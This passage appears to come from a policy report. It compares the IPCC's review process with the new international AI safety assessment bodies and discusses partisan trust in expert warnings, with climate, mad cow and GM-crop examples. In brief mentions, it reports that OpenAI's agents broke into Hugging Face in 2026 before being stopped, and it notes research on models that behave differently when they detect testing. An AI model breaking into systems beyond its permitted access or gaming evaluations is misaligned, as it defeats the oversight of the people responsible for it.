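2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau of scientists elected by the governments chooses among them. For the assessment published from 2021 to 2023, it picked 721 people from 2,858 nominees.
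3. The authors, whom the IPCC doesn't pay, write a first draft, and any expert who registers can comment on it.
4. They write a second draft and a short summary for policymakers, on which both experts and governments comment. The authors must answer every comment in writing, and separate review editors check that they have done so. The 2021 volume on the physics of climate change drew 78,007 comments.
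5. Governments comment on a final draft of the summary.
6. Delegates from all the governments meet for a week or more and approve the summary line by line. They must reach consensus, and the authors are there to reject changes that contradict the chapters. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them.

The last step, government approval, gives an IPCC summary unusual authority because ministers can't easily dismiss a sentence their own government approved. Saudi Arabia and the United States have both approved statements that people are warming the planet, which no petition could have achieved.

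The procedure takes years, though, and because it requires consensus, every government has some power to remove what it dislikes. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, delegates cut figures from the summary that showed how emissions had grown in richer and poorer groups of countries, because they feared the figures would weaken their positions in treaty negotiations. The figures stayed in the chapters, which far fewer people read. Approval also doesn't commit a government to do anything. In October 2018 governments approved a report on global warming of 1.5 °C, and two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it.

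### Attacks on the IPCC

The first serious attack on the IPCC's honesty was about its procedure. At a meeting in Madrid in November 1995, governments agreed on the sentence "The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate." After the meeting, Benjamin Santer, the American scientist who led the chapter behind that sentence, made the changes the chapter still needed to reflect review comments and the discussion in Madrid.

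When the report came out in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused Santer and his co-authors in the Wall Street Journal of corrupting peer review. He pointed out that after the meeting they had changed or removed more than fifteen passages, several of which had expressed doubt. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, made similar charges. Santer and his co-authors replied that the rules required them to respond to comments, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. The IPCC's leaders supported them. Later research has greatly strengthened the case for human influence, so Seitz was wrong if he meant that the edits had hidden the truth. But outsiders had no simple way to see who had approved each change. The IPCC introduced its review editors in 1999.

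In November 2009, weeks before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone published more than a thousand emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. In one, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960. For the cover of a 1999 report, Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring curve without explaining this on the graph. In another email, he told a colleague that they would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report.

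Several inquiries followed. The fullest, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' rigour and honesty were not in doubt, but that the graph had been misleading and that they had not been properly open with critics who asked for data. Russell's team also downloaded public temperature records, wrote its own program in about two days and found much the same warming trend as the unit, which defended the unit's work better than testimonials could. The two papers that Jones wanted to exclude appeared in the IPCC report anyway, since no single author controls a chapter.

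The IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change wrongly put the chance that the Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 at "very high". The glaciers are far too thick to melt that fast. The IPCC took the date from a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine story about one scientist's remarks. When an Indian government paper challenged alarm about the glaciers in November 2009, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the date was poorly founded.

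The date appeared in one sentence of a volume of nearly a thousand pages, and not in the summary that governments had approved. Still, a reviewer had questioned the passage before publication, and the authors had left it in. Pachauri's insult did more damage because it showed him treating a critic who was partly right as an enemy.

### New rules, and a tendency to understate

In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In August the council's committee, chaired by the economist Harold Shapiro, reported that the process had worked well overall, but that the IPCC had been slow to correct errors and had no policy on conflicts of interest. It also found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements too vague to be tested. It recommended shorter terms for leaders, stricter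 checks on sources outside scientific journals, and better enforcement by review editors.

The IPCC adopted most of this in 2010 and 2011. Anyone can now report a suspected error, and a written procedure sets out who must examine it and how the IPCC publishes a correction. Authors have to declare financial and other interests before their appointment and update the declaration every year. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict of interest, so an author who holds one may serve, but the IPCC is supposed to balance the team with people who think differently. The same rule would be useful in AI, where many of the people who have studied the risk of extinction have strong opinions about it.

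In *Climate Change Prediction: Erring on the Side of Least Drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Jessica O'Reilly and Michael Oppenheimer compared some IPCC projections with later observations and found that, despite the glacier affair, the IPCC had more often been too cautious than too alarming. The IPCC's 2007 report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out any future acceleration of ice flow in Greenland and Antarctica because the models could not yet estimate it. The next report, in 2013, included some of this acceleration and projected a rise of 26 to 82 centimetres.

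Brysse and colleagues attributed the underestimates to scientists valuing restraint and expecting more criticism for a false alarm than for a warning that proves too mild. The evidence comes from a limited set of predictions, and the IPCC's temperature projections were about right. Still, the evidence suggests that officials should not treat the top of a consensus range as the worst case.

### Three bodies that assess AI

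AI has no exact equivalent of the IPCC, but three international groups now do some of the same work.

Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and a team of more than thirty writes. Bengio and colleagues say that outside specialists review it first, followed by companies, civil society groups, and advisers nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations. The list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers, not the governments, decide the report's content. Contributors include Hinton and two critics of extinction forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor.

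Singapore's government organised the second group. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* in July, after a meeting in May. More than a hundred people from thirteen countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The steering committee included a Singaporean official and the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

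The third is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's forty members from more than 2,600 candidates in 140 countries, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that they serve for three years. The panel covers topics from children's rights to jobs, but not military uses.

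| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report 2026 | Singapore Consensus 2026 | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate research | Assess emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Agree on priorities for safety research | Assess benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI |
| Authors | Hundreds, from government and observer nominations | Over 30 writers led by a chair | Over 100 contributors to a meeting and report | 40 members appointed by the General Assembly |
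| Outside review | Two main drafts, with written answers to comments | Specialists, government nominees, companies and civil society | Discussion among participants | UN has no power to review findings |
| Speed | Five to seven years for a full assessment | Yearly | Yearly so far | Yearly, with short briefs in between |
| Company data | Little need for it | Published evidence, with companies commenting on drafts | Developers described their practices for AI agents | Public accounts of incidents |
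| Government sign-off | Line by line for summaries | None | None | None |

The AI groups work much faster than the IPCC, and they need to. The *International AI Safety Report* used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded in February that AI systems could not yet operate on their own for long periods. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The UN panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September, about two months after it happened, which is much sooner than the IPCC's procedure would have allowed.

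Limited access to evidence is a bigger weakness. A climate scientist in Kenya can download the same temperature records as one in California, but the best evidence about an unreleased AI model is inside the company that built it. None of the three groups can compel a company to share that evidence. A UN panel that reads a company's public account of an incident has about as much access as a journalist, though more expertise.

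The lack of government approval saves time and prevents cuts like those delegates made in Berlin, but it also lets governments ignore the result. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Line-by-line approval would be hard to introduce for AI because the United States and China, where nearly all the leading companies are based, could each hold up a sentence.

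The three groups also overlap. Bengio chairs the first, sits on the steering committee of the second and co-chairs the third with the journalist Maria Ressa. Several other people work on more than one. The UN panel's account of the "evidence dilemma", in which officials must act before the evidence is clear, comes from the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio is open about his fears and has dozens of colleagues who can disagree with him, but the three documents are not independent of each other.

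### How they report disagreement on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* has covered expert disagreement from the start. The UK government's summary of the 2024 interim version noted that experts disagreed about how fast AI would improve. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who consider extinction plausible and researchers who don't, and explain which assumptions divide them. They don't estimate how many hold each view. Explaining the assumptions is more useful than a count, because an official can see which future observations would favour one side.

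The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) mostly avoids the dispute over the chance of losing control of AI by focusing on what to study. People who disagree about that chance can still agree that someone should study it. The paper calls for clear red lines and for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. The contributors' high level of agreement is real, but officials would be wrong to cite it as agreement that the danger is large.

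The UN panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreement. In its September brief, as Tucker and colleagues quote it, the panel reported that some experts consider extinction plausible, that others "dismiss these scenarios as highly unlikely", and that no reliable estimate exists. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. Reading only the release would leave a stronger impression of the risk than reading the brief.

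The panel's July report carries a notice that it represents a "broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. This makes agreement among forty people possible, but readers can't tell which points some of them doubted. Courts address this problem by publishing dissenting judgments under the judges' names. Until the panel does something similar, officials can ask individual members about their doubts, since members serve in a personal capacity and are free to answer.

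The two reports can also seem to contradict each other when they define a term differently. The *International AI Safety Report* counts a situation as a loss of control only if regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel counts any situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. OpenAI stopped its agents, so the summer's incident was not a loss of control by the first definition, but it came much closer to one by the second.

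Some critics think the panel has hidden a different disagreement. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and argues that this apparently neutral wording is a political choice. As Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report blames harm mainly on "design and deployment decisions" (p. 38), so the panel did not overlook these people. The omission still matters because legislators tend to copy definitions, and few will read that far into the report.

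### Whether governments have used the reports

Governments have praised these reports more than they have relied on them. The British and Indian ministers responsible for AI, Kanishka Narayan and Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote forewords to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and each connected it to existing policy. Narayan expected a shared understanding of AI to help people adopt it, and Vaishnaw called for fair access to data and computing power. Neither foreword commits a government to act on the chapter about loss of control.

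A better example comes from California, where the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 drew on the report's first edition, from January 2025, and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society. The report gave the governor's advisers a description of the risks that neither the sponsors nor the opponents of SB 1047 had written, though it did not cause the law.

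Officials at the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes and the European Union's AI Office helped with the Singapore Consensus, and could use it when deciding which research to fund. The UN panel's report was meant to give governments a common starting point at their first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel is not allowed to recommend policies, but António Guterres did so when he launched its report, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

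The IPCC's first report, in 1990, led fairly directly to the UN climate convention, but that took two years, so it is early to judge the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel will publish another annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

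## Keeping trust across parties and with the public

Unlike a warning from an international panel, an AI law has to win a vote in a legislature, where each party watches what the other supports. A legislator who associates a warning with the other party may dismiss it without looking at the evidence. By 2025, some legislators in the United States were dismissing AI safety experts' warnings in this way.

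### How a warning gets a party label

Politicians often make a warning seem partisan by acting on it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety gave Republicans who wanted less regulation a reason to see the subject as a Democratic one. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

The remedy an expert proposes can also affect whether people believe the warning. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed Americans a scientific forecast of global warming together with a way of dealing with it. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise as much as forecast when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. An expert who warns of a danger and proposes a new federal agency at the same time may therefore fail to convince people who would have believed the warning on its own.

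A label makes a warning less informative even to an official who is trying to be fair. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A neutral expert would raise the alarm 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it were not. After hearing the alarm, the official should put the danger at

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

Now suppose the official believes that the expert's party wants regulation anyway, and that the expert would therefore raise the alarm 95% of the time if the model were dangerous and 80% of the time if it were not. The same alarm then raises the official's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous only from 20% to about 23%. The warning has almost no effect even if the official is wrong about the expert.

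### Leicht's argument and the events of 2026

In 2025 the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that the field still relied on offering politicians neutral explanations of AI, and that this had stopped working. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, and the experts who could explain it also advised caution. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met prominent safety advocates repeatedly, and went on to found the country's AI safety institute and host the Bletchley summit. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, often wrongly, and had less use for a neutral introduction. The experts also no longer looked neutral, since an aide could learn from one search which side someone had taken on SB 1047.

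Leicht also thought the field had little political power to fall back on. People told pollsters they supported safety rules, but they did not rank the subject highly. Republicans punished the field as a Democratic cause, while Democrats did little to defend it. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance told the audience, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." Parties sometimes agree quietly on cheap measures that voters don't notice, but the measures AI safety advocates wanted were expensive.

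Leicht warned against renaming AI safety "AI security", because officials would soon notice the same people making the same proposals. He also warned against taking easy wins, such as state laws or alliances with environmentalists against data centres. He expected opponents to blame the field for every unpopular rule that resulted.

Some of this looks wrong after 2026. Leicht saw little hope that Democrats would make AI safety a priority that year, but in September, 107 House Democrats asked for votes on AI safeguards. He doubted that state laws were worth the political cost, but the main proposals before Congress in December would leave stronger state laws in place. He had acknowledged that an accident could change the politics, but thought advocates could not count on one. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, was closer to what happened. She thought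 an AI failure might revive officials' interest, and advised advocates to have proposals ready. When Coxon resigned, members of Congress already had several bills to bring out.

Leicht was right that experts would find it hard to look neutral again. The Defense Department was posting slogans against effective altruism in the same month that Congress took up the warnings. He was also describing leading politicians in the main AI countries, so García Martínez's finding that most British parliamentarians still knew little about AI in 2025 does not contradict his point.

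Some AI questions divide the parties more than others. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from 1, for a sceptic of AI, to 5, for a booster. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that the scores were largely mixed across the parties except on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. A Republican can still support testing AI models without breaking with the party, but that may change.

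Advocates will need some Republican votes. The day after the election, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expected Democrats to hold as many as 261 seats in the House and perhaps 56 in the Senate, on some measures their best result since Watergate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. So even with 56 seats in the Senate, Democrats would need at least four Republican senators and, in practice, President Trump's consent to pass most AI laws.

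### Conservatives, unions and religious groups

Some advocates looked for allies outside the field. In March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met in a church hall under the name Humans First. The speakers and organisers included Joe Allen, an associate of the Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Jeremy Ornstein, who had become prominent in the climate campaign Sunrise. A month later the group announced that it was now an organisation of conservatives, led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the left and right spoke and worked too differently to share an organisation (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026).

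The same article traced Humans First to a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early money from Open Philanthropy. Some of Trump's allies therefore called it "astroturf", a campaign that looks like a popular movement but serves rich donors. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, said a regulatory programme had been repackaged for conservatives. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group, claimed effective altruists hired Republican lobbyists for cover while their donors and staff remained overwhelmingly Democratic. Kremer replied that Humans First had separated from the Center before she joined and had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor.

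Nobody seems to dispute where the group came from, but whether donors still control it is a separate question. A list of everyone who has funded it since the separation would do much to show whether they do. Its programme is weak evidence either way. In May more than sixty Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. A front for AI safety donors would ask for that, but so would conservatives who had reached the same view independently. Allen, for example, had published a book against merging people with machines in 2023, so he did not need the group to supply his opinions.

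Other efforts to broaden support have been more open about who is involved. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has the support of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America. The same list includes the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, so readers can see that AI safety groups are taking part. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than fifty member organisations, names Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute among its founders. It also advertises campaigns using messages "proven to move people from concern to action", a phrase that a suspicious official might well use against it.

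People in the field disagree about whether such alliances are wise. Alex McCoy, who ran Humans First's work with the left, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that the organised groups who turn up will shape the law. Leicht replied in the same article that a movement that took up every complaint about AI would end up dropping extinction risk. He also feared that a badly run popular campaign would damage the field's reputation for expertise. The Center for AI Safety ran into this problem when clips surfaced in which its director of public engagement, John Sherman, said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. It parted with him about two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the words.

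Critics distrust the field for opposite reasons, and a new ally will face both kinds of suspicion. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, alleged that effective altruists had planned the public campaign for a slowdown. Three weeks later, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argued that the movement was too close to AI companies to lead one.

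### Money and results in the November elections

Most of the spending on AI came from two networks of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund, favors light regulation. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) cites a tracker that recorded $79 million of AI spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Gage's total is lower, at $72.3 million, because Gage used different criteria for which committees to include.

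The two networks spent most of their money, $50.7 million, on primaries, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign observers told Sledge that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Most of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI, according to Curi (2026) in *Three questions that will define AI's political power*.

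The table lists the main contests with figures reported by Sataua or in Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026).

| Contest | Spending for light regulation or data centres | Spending for stronger safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
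| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Not given | Graham lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Not given | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won |
| Florida 25th | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,426 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (R) | Not given | Flint lost |
| California 11th | Not given | Over $3 million for Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |

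Neither side can claim much of a victory in New York. Leading the Future kept Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, out of Congress. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent attacked the industry's support for Graham with the nickname "Data Center Darline".

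Win rates are even less informative. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that Tomorrow Together, a Democratic committee that favours regulation, won all six races it spent in. But Democrats won nearly everywhere. If each of its candidates had a 90% chance of winning without help, there was about a 53% chance that all six would win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how the cryptocurrency industry's main network inflated its record. The network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

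The money may reduce trust in the experts whether or not it changed any election results. Moskowitz returns to Congress after AI safety donors paid for a campaign to replace him, and may remember that when an AI safety researcher asks for a meeting. Wiener's opponents criticised the money that Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, had spent on him. He answered that it supported him because he was the first American lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not use the money in elections. Even under such a condition, a gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees the rest of its budget for campaigning.

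Rouhandeh reports that AI-sceptic groups also spent more than $1 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, a former critic whose office in 2023 published the Science Committee's complaint about AI safety research.

### What the polls asked

Two polls about the same election seem to contradict each other. In a poll by the Republican firm Cygnal, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Hiscott and Hendrycks cite another poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

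Most of the gap probably comes from the pollsters asking different kinds of question. Voters who have to choose the main reason for their vote will usually choose something like the cost of living, but they can still call AI a major factor when asked about it separately. In the second poll too, more people named corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than named AI. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents also named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies.

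Opposition to data centres is the clearest result. The side that wanted to limit them won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters opposed building them in their own community. People dislike data centres for reasons such as electricity prices, noise and water use, so these votes are weak evidence of fear that AI will escape control. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said voters felt that the world was moving faster and was less in their control, and that they were not angry about one specific thing AI was doing.

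Transformer cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which extinction came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Seismic's foundation signed the Pro-Human declaration, so it had no obvious reason to want that result.

The public is less divided by party on AI than Congress is. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. While this remains true, experts have a better chance of avoiding a party label.

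Governments could also ask the public directly, but they have not done it well. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied consultations on AI in three countries. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. None of the governments advertised widely, and officials gave little sign of having used the responses. Over half of the Colombian responses came from academics, so officials there mostly heard from the kinds of people they already consult.

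### Experiments on legislators

Two field experiments tested how outside information affects serving legislators. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices in late 2021. Each office was randomly sent one of six messages, all of which included an invitation to a webinar. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, while others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. Half of the six messages dealt with economic and international competition, and the other half with social and ethical effects.

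The researchers counted clicks on the links, registrations for the webinar and attendance. Compared with the control messages, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These increases are relative, so if 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control message, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The difference between expert information and stories is too small to matter. Offices were equally interested in the ethical and economic versions, and Schiff and Schiff write that ethical messages did as well with both parties. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions responded more, as did states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

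The result helps explain why Leicht's 2023 method worked. A year before ChatGPT, legislators in both parties were willing to read about AI's harms, especially where they knew little about it. But a click shows interest rather than trust, and the person who clicked may have been an assistant, or an opponent looking for something to attack. Nobody asked the legislators afterwards whether they believed the message, and none of the messages warned of extinction. Most of the legislators also didn't know the think tank, whereas an AI safety group in 2026 already has a reputation.

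In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) came closer to measuring trust by looking at what legislators did with the information. As an intern for the veterans' caucus of an unnamed state legislature, he briefed 76 legislators one at a time. He briefed each on four bills chosen at random from sixteen. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others.

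His briefings pointed out a serious drafting error in one of the bills. Legislators who heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill, even though its sponsor had corrected it by then, so they were evidently using what the intern told them. The briefings had the most effect on legislators who were already inclined to agree, so they made it easier for people to follow their leanings and did little to convert opponents.

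Discussion between legislators did more to build support across party lines. In another of Zelizer's experiments, new members from both parties discussed randomly chosen bills at their caucus meetings. When members had not discussed a bill, they supported it less if its sponsor was from the other party, even when the sponsor's general views were equally close to their own. Discussion nearly eliminated this gap. Zelizer also found that legislators who were not briefed, but shared an office with someone who was, showed almost 80% of the effect of a briefing.

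These were easy conditions. Veterans' bills had support in both parties, no lobbyist in the state represented veterans, and the briefings came from inside the legislature. AI experts come from outside the legislature and face hundreds of lobbyists. Still, the results suggest that a researcher might do better to brief the new House AI safety caucus, which has seven Republicans, and let its members talk to their colleagues than to visit sceptical offices one by one.

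### Climate science and the Republican party

American climate scientists agreed with each other much more than AI researchers do, and they still lost the trust of many Republicans. Climate change was not always a partisan issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised to fight the greenhouse effect in his 1988 campaign, and he signed the UN climate convention in 1992. In 1997 Gallup found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun. By 2008, 76% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans thought so, although the evidence had become stronger since 1997.

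Trust in climate scientists divided in the same way. In 2016, Pew found that 70% of liberal Democrats trusted them a lot to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with 15% of conservative Republicans. Better explanations would probably not have closed the gap. A 2012 study of 1,540 American adults by Dan Kahan and colleagues found that those who knew more science were more divided along cultural lines about the risk of climate change.

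Scientists were only partly responsible. Fossil fuel companies funded efforts to cast doubt on climate science, the best-known campaigner was a former Democratic vice president, Al Gore, and most of the proposed remedies involved taxes or regulation. There is some evidence that a different messenger helps. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested a month of online advertisements in two congressional districts. The speakers included a retired general and a former Republican congressman. Republicans in those districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change is happening and harmful.

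The division made federal policy easy to undo. President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris climate agreement in January 2025, and that July Congress cut back the clean-energy tax credits that Democrats had passed without any Republican votes in 2022. In January 2026 he announced that the country would leave the UN climate convention and the IPCC. The next month the Environmental Protection Agency revoked its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which had been the basis for federal limits on emissions. The National Academies had reported in September 2025 that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute, but the agency based its decision mainly on a new reading of the law, so it did not have to refute that evidence.

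Leicht suggested in 2025 that one party's cause will make progress whenever that party governs, because the other party finds it hard to repeal everything. Climate policy shows the risk of relying on this. A Democratic AI law passed without Republican votes could be undone too.

### Mad cow disease and genetically modified crops

In Europe, food safety officials lost the public's trust even though the issue did not divide political parties. British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, in 1986. An expert committee under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded in 1989 that the disease was most unlikely to affect people, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this conclusion was wrong. Ministers repeated the conclusion but mostly left out the warning. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old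 daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras.

On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably caused a new fatal brain disease in people. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. In 2000 an official inquiry led by Lord Phillips found that the government had not lied, but had been so anxious to prevent panic that people felt betrayed when the truth came out.

Two weeks after the announcement, the European Commission approved imports of genetically modified soya. The first shipments arrived that autumn, mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it. In January 1997 the Commission also approved a modified maize. Its scientific committees had found no safety problem, but almost all member governments had opposed the approval.

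Officials were asking people to trust scientific assurances about genetically modified food just after assurances about BSE had failed. Claire Marris, Brian Wynne and colleagues held focus groups in five European countries for a study published in 2001. Participants wanted to know who would benefit, who had decided, and what would happen if the experts were wrong again, and they often brought up BSE. Misunderstanding genetics was not the main reason they objected. Being able to choose seems to have mattered too. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled paste made from modified tomatoes in February 1996, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million cans before the wider backlash ended sales in 1999.

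BSE doesn't fully explain the opposition to genetic engineering. In 1997, 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against it, although Austria did not find its first case of BSE until 2001. Environmental groups also campaigned hard and supermarkets competed to remove modified ingredients, but BSE had given all of them an example that was hard to dismiss.

Governments followed public opinion. In June 1999 five countries, including France and Italy, said they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops, and the European Union authorised no more until 2004. The experts' assurance about the food itself has held up well. In 2010 the Commission summarised 130 research projects and concluded that modified crops were not riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. But when the Union let governments ban cultivation in 2015 without having to dispute the science, seventeen countries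 did so across their whole territory.
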